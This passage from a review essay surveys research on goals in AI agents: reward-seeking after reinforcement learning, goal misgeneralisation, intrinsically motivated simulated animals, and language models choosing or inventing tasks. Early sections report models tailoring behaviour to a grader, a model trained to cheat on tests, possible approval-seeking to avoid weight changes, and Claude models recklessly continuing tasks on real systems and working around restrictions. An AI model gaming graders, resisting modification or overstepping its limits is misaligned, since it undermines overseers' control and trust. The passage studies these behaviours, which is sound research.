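| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Reinforcement learning thus made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In a set of 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters of style, such as the type of quotation marks, although the trend varied between evaluations. How the models handled conflicts between the preferences of users and leadership changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

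These results count against the simple claim that trained models do not pursue reward. Late in training, the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty mostly gave up the task. This comes close to Turner's own criterion for a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. However, documents about honesty may have made the models more honest whether or not they sought reward. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. A model may also seek reward in tasks that look like its training but not in ordinary conversation.

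Reinforcement learning can also select among policies that a language model already has. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model almost always answered as Alice. The researchers set up this conflict on purpose, so the result shows how such a failure can arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

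Language models also go through several stages of training, and an early stage may leave goals that later stages do not remove. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a much simpler setting. They trained 96 small maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained them again with a second goal. Afterwards, the agents still tended to favour features of their first goal, even features that the second goal did not share. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of training could change which objects an agent preferred.

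In 2026, far more capable models also kept pursuing tasks when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When its researchers edited the record of one incident to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including some in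 which models worked around restrictions. In the security incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no single cause in the models' training. The models pursued that task without the limits their developers expected, but nobody has established that this arose in the same way as the CoinRun agent's failure.

### Is "wrong goal" only a description?

A sceptic can say that all these systems simply generalised badly, and that the "wrong goal" exists only in the observer's account. Any system can be described as having some goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Goals explain something only if an agent with a wrong goal differs from one that has merely lost its skill.

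Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One treats it as the path of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as the output of a device that follows some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior probability of R, summed over the possible reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior probability of d, summed over the possible rules

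If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation, they count this as goal misgeneralisation. They tried the method on paths in a small grid. One policy always went to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill. However, the result depends on the observer's list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

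Brown and Young looked for structure in the choices themselves. They put 108 agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. If an agent has consistent preferences, it should be possible to give every object a score s so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers calculated scores from some pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. About 90% of these predictions were correct. Random failure would not produce such consistency, but a network that simply reacted more strongly to some shapes than others might.

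Interventions provide more direct evidence against the sceptic's view, because they do not depend on finding the best description of a path. When Mini and colleagues chose a place in the maze and changed one activation in the network, the agent often went there. That activation affected where the agent went, whether or not anyone described the cheese as its goal. There is no comparable evidence for the CoinRun agent, so the sceptic's description may be adequate in that case.

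Whether a choice is wrong does depend on the observer. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in their training had made shape more important than colour. The gem was the wrong choice only if the designers had wanted lines, and the reward did not include that preference.

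## Simulated animals that explore without any external reward

The CoinRun and cheese-maze agents learned goals that differed from the intended ones, but people had still set them a task. An agent can also train without a task, on intrinsic motivation alone. The training algorithm then increases a reward computed from the agent's own experience, just as it would increase a reward for coins.

Rewarding an agent only for varied actions does not produce structured behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (Hadi, 2026), an account of a talk by a researcher in this field, contrasts such an agent with a baby playing on the floor. The baby's play has structure even though the baby has no task, whereas the agent ends up acting as randomly as it can.

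*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides the better signals into knowledge-based signals, which concern how well the agent can predict the world, and competence-based signals, which concern how well the agent can control the world.

### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The simplest knowledge-based signal is prediction error. The agent trains a world model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The reward is high when the model considered the actual result unlikely:

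r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

An agent trained in this way got through the early levels of a Mario game without receiving the game's score. However, it can get stuck on anything random. A television showing random pictures never stops being surprising, so the agent keeps watching it. Hadi also describes a simulated swimmer that twitched its joints on the spot and never approached a nearby ball, because the twitching already produced enough prediction error.

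Learning progress avoids the television by rewarding improvement in the model instead of its errors. It compares the current model with an older copy:

r = log p_new(next observation | …) − log p_old(next observation | …)

The following probabilities are only for illustration. The first reward uses the new model, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| What the agent watches | Probability from the old model | Probability from the new model | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
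|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| A toy it is learning to work | 10% | 40% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| A television showing one of 100 pictures at random | 1% | 1% | 4.6 | 0 |

Another method, called disagreement, trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. With enough experience, the models all predict the average of random noise, so the agent no longer gets a reward for watching it.

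These signals also fade as the agent learns. Once the model predicts a toy perfectly, the toy brings no more reward, so the agent has to move on. That suits exploration, but *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) argues that it prevents an agent from settling into a stable pattern of behaviour like an animal's.

### Rewards for control

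Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. The formula is

E = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing the action A

Here S′ is the later observation, and I is mutual information, the amount that observing S′ reveals about A. The maximum makes this a measure of what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. If every action has a single certain result, the formula reduces to

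E = log₂(number of different observations the agent can bring about)

In one maze of 10 by 10 squares, an agent could move in four directions or stay still. Salge and colleagues report that its empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, from which it could reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, from which it could reach about 46. Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. In another grid, where the agent could push a box, empowerment was higher near the box only if the agent could see it.

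The number of steps the agent looks ahead also matters. If it could reach every square from every other within that many steps, all squares have the same empowerment, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Salge and colleagues also note that empowerment is not a drive to explore. An agent that already has many options may stay where it is, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

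Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole patterns of behaviour. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call their method DIAYN, after the title. At the start of each episode, a program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy, which acts on that number throughout. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. Training maximises

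I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

The first term is high when the states S reveal the skill Z. The second is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the actions A within each skill. To increase the first term, the agent receives this reward at each step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1/50 (chance), 3.2 if it gives a probability of one half, and 3.9 if it is certain.

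The discriminator receives states and not actions because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot is gripping a cup if the cup stays still. The entropy term helps push the skills apart, since a skill with varied actions would often stray into the states of a neighbouring skill.

Eysenbach and colleagues tried the method on simulated bodies, including a "half cheetah". In some of the skills it learned, the cheetah ran forwards or backwards at different speeds, and in others it did flips or fell over. On two classic control problems, balancing a pole and driving a weak car up a hill, the method found several different solutions without receiving the reward for solving them.

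### Agents that set and choose goals

Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that represent, select and master goals of their own. They define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a place, and R_g is a function that scores progress towards it, such as the remaining distance with a minus sign. The agent then repeats a loop:

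1. It observes its situation and samples a goal.
2. It acts, using a policy that receives both the observation and the goal.
3. It scores the attempt with R_g.
4. It updates its policy and, in more advanced versions, its goals, its scoring function and its way of choosing goals.

If the agent aims for one place and ends up at another, it can still learn from the attempt by treating it as a successful example of reaching the second place.

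Learning progress can also guide the choice of goals. The agent then measures progress in its success rate instead of its predictions. Suppose that its success rate has risen from 20% to 40% at stacking blocks, but has stayed at 100% for touching a block, at 0% for reaching the ceiling and at 50% for winning a coin toss. It should practise stacking. An agent that simply preferred goals of medium difficulty might waste its time on the coin toss. Some systems use the size of the change in either direction, so the agent returns to a goal that it has begun to forget. (Learning progress is also among the things that Colas and colleagues list as motivating people to explore.)

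This is a fuller kind of goal selection than the maze network's, because it depends on the agent's record of its own success. But engineers usually define the list or range of goals the agent selects from and write the scoring function. Only a few systems learn all of these parts. Colas and colleagues count DIAYN as completely autotelic because it trains its own discriminator to do the scoring. Yet DIAYN draws its skills at random, so it creates goals but has no reason to choose one over another.

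### A simulated fish that gives up and tries again

Larval zebrafish are useful for studying behaviour without external reward because they are hard to train to do tasks for food. They are also transparent, so researchers can record activity across the whole brain. Keller and colleagues modelled an experiment by Mu and colleagues, who held a fish's head still above a moving striped pattern that made the fish perceive itself as drifting backwards. In one condition, the fish's attempts to swim changed the pattern as real swimming would. When the attempts had no effect, the fish struggled, gave up for a while and then tried again, a pattern of behaviour researchers call futility-induced passivity.

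Mu and colleagues traced the switch to neurons and astrocytes, another kind of brain cell. Some neurons signal that swimming has failed, and astrocytes gradually accumulate these signals. When the total gets high enough, the astrocytes activate other neurons that suppress swimming. Manipulating the astrocytes showed that the fish do not reliably give up without them.

The simulated fish had a body of six linked segments, vision, a sense of its joints and a recurrent policy. It first swam in a natural setting, where it learned a world model that the researchers then froze. In the experiment, where swimming had no effect, it trained a second model. The mismatch ε is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, and the reward is

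r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatch. Keller and colleagues call this 3M-Progress. To see why it produces switching, suppose that the mismatch is 1 when the fish swims, because it expects to move and doesn't, and 0 when it rests.

| Recent behaviour | Running average | Reward for swimming | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly swimming | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mostly resting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

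The fish gets more reward by changing its behavior, whatever it has been doing. The reward does not fade with learning, because one of the two models never changes.

By ten million steps, these agents were alternating between activity and passivity. Agents trained on prediction error, novelty, disagreement or learning progress tried various strategies and then settled into constant swimming or constant rest.

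Keller and colleagues then matched each recorded brain cell to the most similar unit in the agent. By this measure, the 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the variation that one fish's brain activity could predict in another's. However, Hadi points out that two patterns account for almost all of the fish's brain activity in this situation, which makes a good match easier to achieve. An agent trained on prediction error accounted for about 60% of the variation, although it behaved quite differently from the fish.

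The switching is also only partly the agent's own discovery, because Keller and colleagues designed the reward with zebrafish behaviour in mind. Its two parts, a mismatch and a running average, correspond to what the neurons and the astrocytes do. They added a penalty for effort to encourage the agent to try resting. In the natural setting, they had also used a shaped reward that taught the agent to rest once it had regained its position. The full procedure therefore included external reward, although the agent never trained on recordings of real fish.

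Even so, this is a clear example of changing strategy when actions have no effect. The agent returns to swimming after each rest, even though swimming can never succeed. In a bandit task, by contrast, switching to another lever may bring a better result.

### Twenty drives in the same fly

The zebrafish study tested a drive designed for one animal's behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 intrinsic objectives in the same simulated fruit fly and compared the results with real flies.

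The flies came from an experiment by Brezovec and colleagues, who held nine of them in place on a floating ball in darkness and recorded their brain activity as they walked and turned. In part of a region called the inferior posterior slope, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. Activity related to walking spread through the rest of the brain only much closer to the turn.

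The simulated fly had a detailed body with compound eyes, a sense of smell and a sense of its own posture and movement. Every tenth of a second, its recurrent policy chose one of seven movement primitives: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Fixed controllers based on recordings of real flies then moved the legs, so the agent had to learn which primitive to choose but not how to walk.

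Seven of the objectives rewarded forms of curiosity, three rewarded visiting varied states and ten rewarded control, including four versions of empowerment and six methods of skill discovery. Each agent made 50 million decisions in five-second training episodes among obstacles and sources of odour, with the intrinsic signal as its only reward. The researchers then froze the policies and put each agent on a virtual ball for nine 30-minute runs without sight or smell.

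A simple classifier was trained to predict turns from the average internal activity 15 to 8 seconds before each turn. A second classifier used only the fly's average turning and forward speed in the same period. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for left and right turns, so chance is 50%.

| Fly or training objective | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from earlier movement |
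|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up (novelty) | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Learning progress | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Contrastive successor features (skill discovery) | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Active pretraining (varied states) | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Model-based active exploration (disagreement between models) | 50.0% | 92.2% |
| Untrained network with DIAYN's design | 53.9% | 52.3% |

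Five other objectives, including two versions of empowerment, scored 50% from internal activity. The remaining nine had no score because their agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The agent trained on prediction error, for example, made 14,997 right turns and no left ones. An agent rewarded for finding odours also turned only right. The 92.2% score for model-based active exploration means little because that agent made just four left turns in four and a half hours.

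Kutscher and colleagues chose DIAYN as the best match both for its high score and because it matched real flies in how well internal activity predicted turns compared with earlier movement. In real flies, internal activity predicted turns about 1.10 times as accurately as earlier movement did. The ratio was the same for DIAYN and slightly below 1 for Never Give Up.

DIAYN also reproduced the variation in turning bias between individual flies. One real fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. The researchers measured this bias as log(right turns/left turns). Its standard deviation was 1.90 across the flies, 2.27 across the DIAYN runs and only 0.34 for the untrained network. They suggest that a fly's small brain may favour one fairly fixed way of exploring, while evolution produces different ways across the population so that the flies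 together cover more ground. However, some of the bias arose because Brezovec and colleagues had mounted some flies slightly off-centre.

In real flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain region correlated with turning speed (r = 0.19), and their sum correlated with forward speed (r = 0.43). The DIAYN network has no left and right sides, so the researchers searched its ten main patterns of activity for a pair that behaved similarly. The best pair gave correlations of 0.15 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 and 0.11 for the best pair in an untrained network.

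### What the fly's predictions mean

Each run of the DIAYN agent used one skill for the full 30 minutes, and the network received the skill number as an input throughout. If one skill mostly turns left and another mostly turns right, a classifier can predict many turns by identifying the skill. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the agent decides on a turn ten seconds in advance.

The same problem may affect the real flies. The classifier pooled turns from all nine, and some flies strongly favoured one side. Based on the turn counts that Kutscher and colleagues report, always guessing each fly's more frequent direction would give a balanced accuracy of about 61%. Part of the classifier's 66.5% for the flies could therefore come from lasting differences between individuals. Kutscher and colleagues interpret the activity as a sign of an ongoing strategy rather than moment-by-moment movements.

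The network's memory also added little. A classifier that used only the DIAYN agent's raw input about its body predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy, three points below the network's best layer. For Never Give Up, the raw input predicted turns better than the network's activity did. The agent's posture and movement already contained most of the information needed to predict a turn. Nobody altered the network's internal activity to see whether the turns changed, so this work has no equivalent of the interventions on the Sokoban and maze networks.

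The ranking of the 20 objectives is tentative too. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so a different random starting point might have changed the order. They also adapted several methods to fit the same training system. Their version of DIAYN gave only a small bonus for varied actions, though action variety is half of the original objective. The result is better evidence that persistent, distinguishable strategies resemble fly behaviour than that flies follow DIAYN's formula.

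The frozen agents kept moving for half an hour without reward, sight or smell, which matters for minimal autonomy. But the untrained networks did so too, turning about 1.4 times a minute. Training added a consistent way of moving for each skill, though a random draw still decided which skill the agent would use.

### Whose standard is it?

Designers wrote all of these signals, so Barandiaran and colleagues' objection to systems that optimise an externally fixed function seems to apply to these agents too. The agents may discover their own skills, but their designers decided that they should learn distinguishable skills or seek surprise.

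The usual reply is that animals did not choose their standards either. Salge and colleagues explain that a burned animal moves away because it feels pain, without working out how fire affects its chances of survival. Evolution has given it pain as a stand-in for survival. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, extend this idea to empowerment. Evolution can't prepare an animal for every situation, so a general preference for having options could guide it where it has no more specific drive. Their examples are sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which increase what their owner can do.

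In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, Keller likewise says of the fish's frozen world model that "animal intelligence is built on top of lots of biological priors". When Hadi asked whether the first stage of training represented evolution or the fish's development, Keller answered that the method only needs some process to supply the model.

The reply defeats the simplest form of the objection, because if a standard from outside ruled out agency, no animal would be an agent. But the two cases still differ. A rat that stops responding to hunger will starve, and on the enactive view, such consequences for the agent itself are what make a norm its own. Nothing comparable depends on DIAYN's reward. After training, the researchers could delete the discriminator and the frozen fly would keep turning exactly as before. Empowerment seems closer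 to a standard of survival, and Salge and colleagues even equate zero empowerment with death, but a program can keep running when its actions have no effect, as the simulated fish did.

The objection also applies less strongly to the particular goals than to the signal that produced them. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote a formula that contains no term for running or flips, and training produced both. The designer's influence was much more direct in the zebrafish study, where the formula rewarded the agent for alternating between two kinds of behaviour.

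## Language models that choose which potion to learn

In the bandit and card-sorting experiments, the researchers told the language models what to aim for, so the models never had to decide for themselves. Most tests of language models work this way. The experimenter supplies a goal and measures how well the model reaches it, so we can't tell from the results which goal the model would have chosen. Most psychology experiments on people have the same limitation.

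*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where the player chooses a new goal on every trial. The models had no built-in rule for choosing goals. Engineers can build one into a language-model agent. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained an agent to predict its own learning progress and choose goals accordingly.

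### The alchemy game

The game comes from an earlier study of people, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024). The player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions and then adds two or four ingredients to a cauldron. Each potion has four possible ingredients, their order matters, and none can be used twice. A two-ingredient potion therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes, and a four-ingredient potion has 24. A flask fills with the potion if the recipe is right and stays empty otherwise.

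Some of the recipes are related, but the player has to discover how.

| Potion | Made from | Hidden link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two basic ingredients | None |
| 2 | The other two basic ingredients | None |
| 3 | Four basic ingredients | Recipe 1 followed by recipe 2 |
| 4 | Four basic ingredients | Unrelated to recipes 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Two other potions | Potion 1, then potion 2 |
| 6 | Two other potions | Two potions not on the menu, made from the two halves of recipe 4 |

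The game begins with 12 practice trials, in which the player must attempt each potion twice. Six blocks of 24 free choices follow. The game ends with a surprise test, in which the player must make every potion four times without feedback, including the two potions that were not on the menu. A player who has made the same potion over and over will score high on the free choices but fail most of the test.

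### How people choose

The 175 participants were students who played for course credit. Most tried to learn all the recipes, although nobody told them to and they earned nothing extra for filling a flask. Many worked on one potion until they found its recipe, then moved on to another. Once they knew all six, some repeated them for practice. On average, they got 40% of their free choices right, and 64% of the test trials for the six potions on the menu.

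Ordinary learning progress can't easily explain why someone would keep working on a potion after repeated failures, because the success rate stays at zero until the first success. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to opening a combination lock by trial and error. Each wrong combination rules out one possibility, so a person who remembers the failures is getting closer. The researchers call this latent learning progress, and measure it for each unsolved potion as

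L = 1 − (different recipes tried / possible recipes)

L is the share of recipes still to try, so a lower number means more progress. It drops to 0 when the player finds the recipe.

The researchers then modelled the probability of choosing a potion as proportional to

exp(β₁ × success rate + β₂ × L)

The weights that best fitted the participants' choices averaged about −4 for β₁ and −3 for β₂. The table applies these weights to a choice between three potions. (The full model updates its estimates gradually.)

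| Potion | Success rate | L | Weighted sum | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 1 | 0 | −4 | 6% |
| Never tried | 0 | 1 | −3 | 17% |
| Half of its recipes ruled out | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 77% |

A player with these weights mostly stays with a half-explored potion until solving it, then moves to a new one, as many participants did.

In a comparison of five models, this one received 63% of the credit for explaining people's choices. A version that also took account of the links between recipes received 22%, and one that used ordinary learning progress received 12%. The result held when the researchers added to every model a tendency to repeat earlier choices, which could also explain why people stay with a potion. The formula for L works only where the possible solutions can be counted, and the researchers say a general definition is still needed.

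Eight participants instead mainly repeated a few potions they could already make. They got 67% of their free choices right but only 46% of the test trials. One participant with a similar approach explained, "I used the one that let me win each time."

### Five models play the game

Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. As in the bandit experiments, each prompt listed the results of all earlier trials, along with the rules and the menu. Each model played 50 times. The table gives averages. Its test scores leave out the two potions that were not on the menu.

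| Player | Free choices right | Test trials right | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous potion | Menu position of favourite potion (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 1.0 |
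| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 2.2 |

A player choosing at random would pick a two-ingredient potion 67% of the time and repeat the previous potion 17% of the time, and its favourite would be at position 3.5 on average.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while they could choose their potions, but much worse than people on the test. Both had a median test score of 17%, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. This fits a strategy of finding one recipe and repeating it. Finding one need not take long, since a player who makes two different guesses at each potion during practice has about a 60% chance of finding at least one recipe by luck.

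Claude also stayed with one potion but usually failed to make it. In all 50 games, its favourite was the first potion on the menu. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so a player who never retried a failed recipe would make any potion within 24 attempts. Claude must therefore have retried many failed recipes instead of changing strategy, even though the prompt recorded every failure.

Gemini came closest to people. It learned nearly all the recipes on the menu without being told to, and it repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did. But its games were much more alike, with a standard deviation in test scores of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people. People also often tested ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, about 13 times per game on average, while Gemini did the equivalent fewer than four times. This habit helps people remember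 what they have tried, so it is less useful to a model with the full record in its prompt. However, shortening the record did not make the models more systematic.

### Reasoning, personas and invented words

The researchers next asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. This made GPT-5 better at the same strategy. It got 99% of its free choices right and repeated the previous potion 98% of the time, but its test score rose only to 32%. Qwen3 changed more. Its repetition rate fell to 69% and its test score doubled to 38%. Gemini, which already knew the recipes, repeated potions less often than people did and spent more time cycling through the whole menu.

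Reasoning may have mattered more in another game, Little Alchemy 2, where players combine elements to discover new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) found that most models explored less well than people, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception. The other models relied mainly on uncertainty when choosing what to try, whereas people also considered empowerment.

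Telling the models that they were students earning course credit did little to make them more human-like. GPT-5 and Qwen3 still repeated potions about 95% of the time. Replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words, such as "daxes" and "blickets", also made little difference. But when the researchers used acrobatic moves instead, Claude's success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45%, so its poor result in the original game doesn't show that it was generally unable to learn recipes.

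The researchers also tested models on a fishing game by Holton and colleagues. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and each net can hold only one kind. Switching to another kind empties the net, but is sometimes worthwhile because the offers change. People tend to stay with their first choice too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each, while Centaur switched too readily. Gemini filled 39.0 nets on average, people 38.6 and GPT-5 36.7. Holton and colleagues' data were public, so they may have been in Gemini's training data.

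### Why a model might repeat a solved potion

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, because it used a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. That label seems too harsh. They introduced the task as a game about creating potions and asked the model which one it would like to create. The record of earlier trials in the prompt labelled the free choices "Learning", but they did not tell the model to learn every recipe or vary its choices, or warn it about the test. Making a potion that is sure to work is a sensible response, and a few students did the same.

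The students' instructions were slightly different, saying they were welcome to repeat a potion or choose another and that the game would become clearer with practice. But a follow-up experiment suggests that this wording does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a web browser, played a reconstruction of the students' version with the original instructions. It repeated the previous potion 84% of the time, got 27% of its free choices right and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat recipes whether or not they had worked. Some of its errors may have come from trouble using the screen rather than from its choice of goals.

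A model that behaves differently from people may still have goals. GPT-5 behaved as if its goal was to fill the flask as often as possible, and it pursued that goal well. But a simpler explanation is that it was continuing a pattern, since after dozens of lines recording the same potion and recipe, another such line is likely to come next. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the recipes never changed. If a known recipe stopped working halfway through, a model trying to fill the flask should look for another, while a model continuing a pattern might not. This would resemble testing whether a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

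Gemini's behaviour also raises the question of whether it chose unsolved potions in order to learn. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents do not explore out of curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned beyond its current context. To test whether an agent chooses actions in order to learn, they propose offering it actions that are about equally useful for the task but differ in how much it can learn from them. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and this preference should disappear when researchers disable the signal that rewards learning.

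The alchemy game resembles the first half of this test, since making a known potion teaches the player nothing new. Gemini looked for unknown recipes, but nobody has identified a signal inside it that rewards learning, or disabled one. Amayuelas and colleagues say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, the right conclusion is that curiosity has not been demonstrated, not that it is absent.

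### Inventing tasks and choosing between them

A menu of potions also leaves out an important part of how people choose goals, which is that they often invent them. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people a list of living-room objects and asked them to invent tasks to pass the time. They gave GPT-4o the same assignment, once with no further information and once with each participant's personal values and thinking style.

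With these profiles, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or playing music. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks but 5% of the model's. When the list of objects included another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, compared with 24% of the model's. Independent raters found GPT-4o's tasks less physically demanding than people's, but more novel and slightly more fun.

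People who valued openness to change invented tasks that the raters found more novel and more fun. Giving GPT-4o a description of a person's values did not reproduce such patterns. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's lack of a body and of motivations of its own. Training could also explain much of it, since a model that learned to give interesting answers would be unlikely to suggest tidying up. The ratings are also not quite comparable, because the raters scored all 575 human tasks but only the first idea that GPT-4o, now an old model, gave for each profile.

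In a later study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a short and a long version of the same task. The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required equally long answers. This difference was larger in more capable models.

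More capable models also made fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is some evidence that their preferences are more consistent, but several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, much as Claude had favoured the top of the potion menu. Excluding those models weakened the trend for choices between questions, and the trend was no longer clear for choices between professional tasks.

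The researchers did not test people on the same choices. They also had no access to the models from before the final stages of training, so they could not tell where the preferences came from. They argue that developers are unlikely to have deliberately trained an aversion to tedious work, because many customers want to use AI for such work.

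## Language-model agents given no task

The language models that chose between potions or tasks picked from options that researchers had written. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six of the most capable models of the time with no task and no list of options.

A language model on its own produces an answer and stops. Szeider therefore put each model inside a program that called it repeatedly. In each cycle, the model could reason and use tools before writing a note to itself, which the program passed to the next cycle. The model could also write, read, search and delete stored memories. Its only other tool sent messages to a human operator, who replied when the agent wrote first.

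Szeider told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles each, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
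| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The pattern depended strongly on the model. Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in all three of their runs. If these patterns had been assigned to the 18 runs at random, any given model would have done this only about 9% of the time.

However, Szeider does not report how he sorted the runs or whether a second reader agreed. He also set the models to answer with little randomness, which tends to make repeated runs alike. This can't fully explain the similarity between runs, because Grok 4 had the lowest randomness setting and still showed each pattern once.

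Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training data and architecture, not from self-awareness. The experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture, since the models differed in both.

### Ten cycles on ant colonies

In one run, o3 first set itself the goal of building up a body of knowledge and chose ant colonies as its subject. It looked at ant colony optimisation, a method that finds short routes by copying how ants find them. Ants leave a scent called pheromone, later ants tend to follow the strongest scent, and the scent fades from routes that few ants use.

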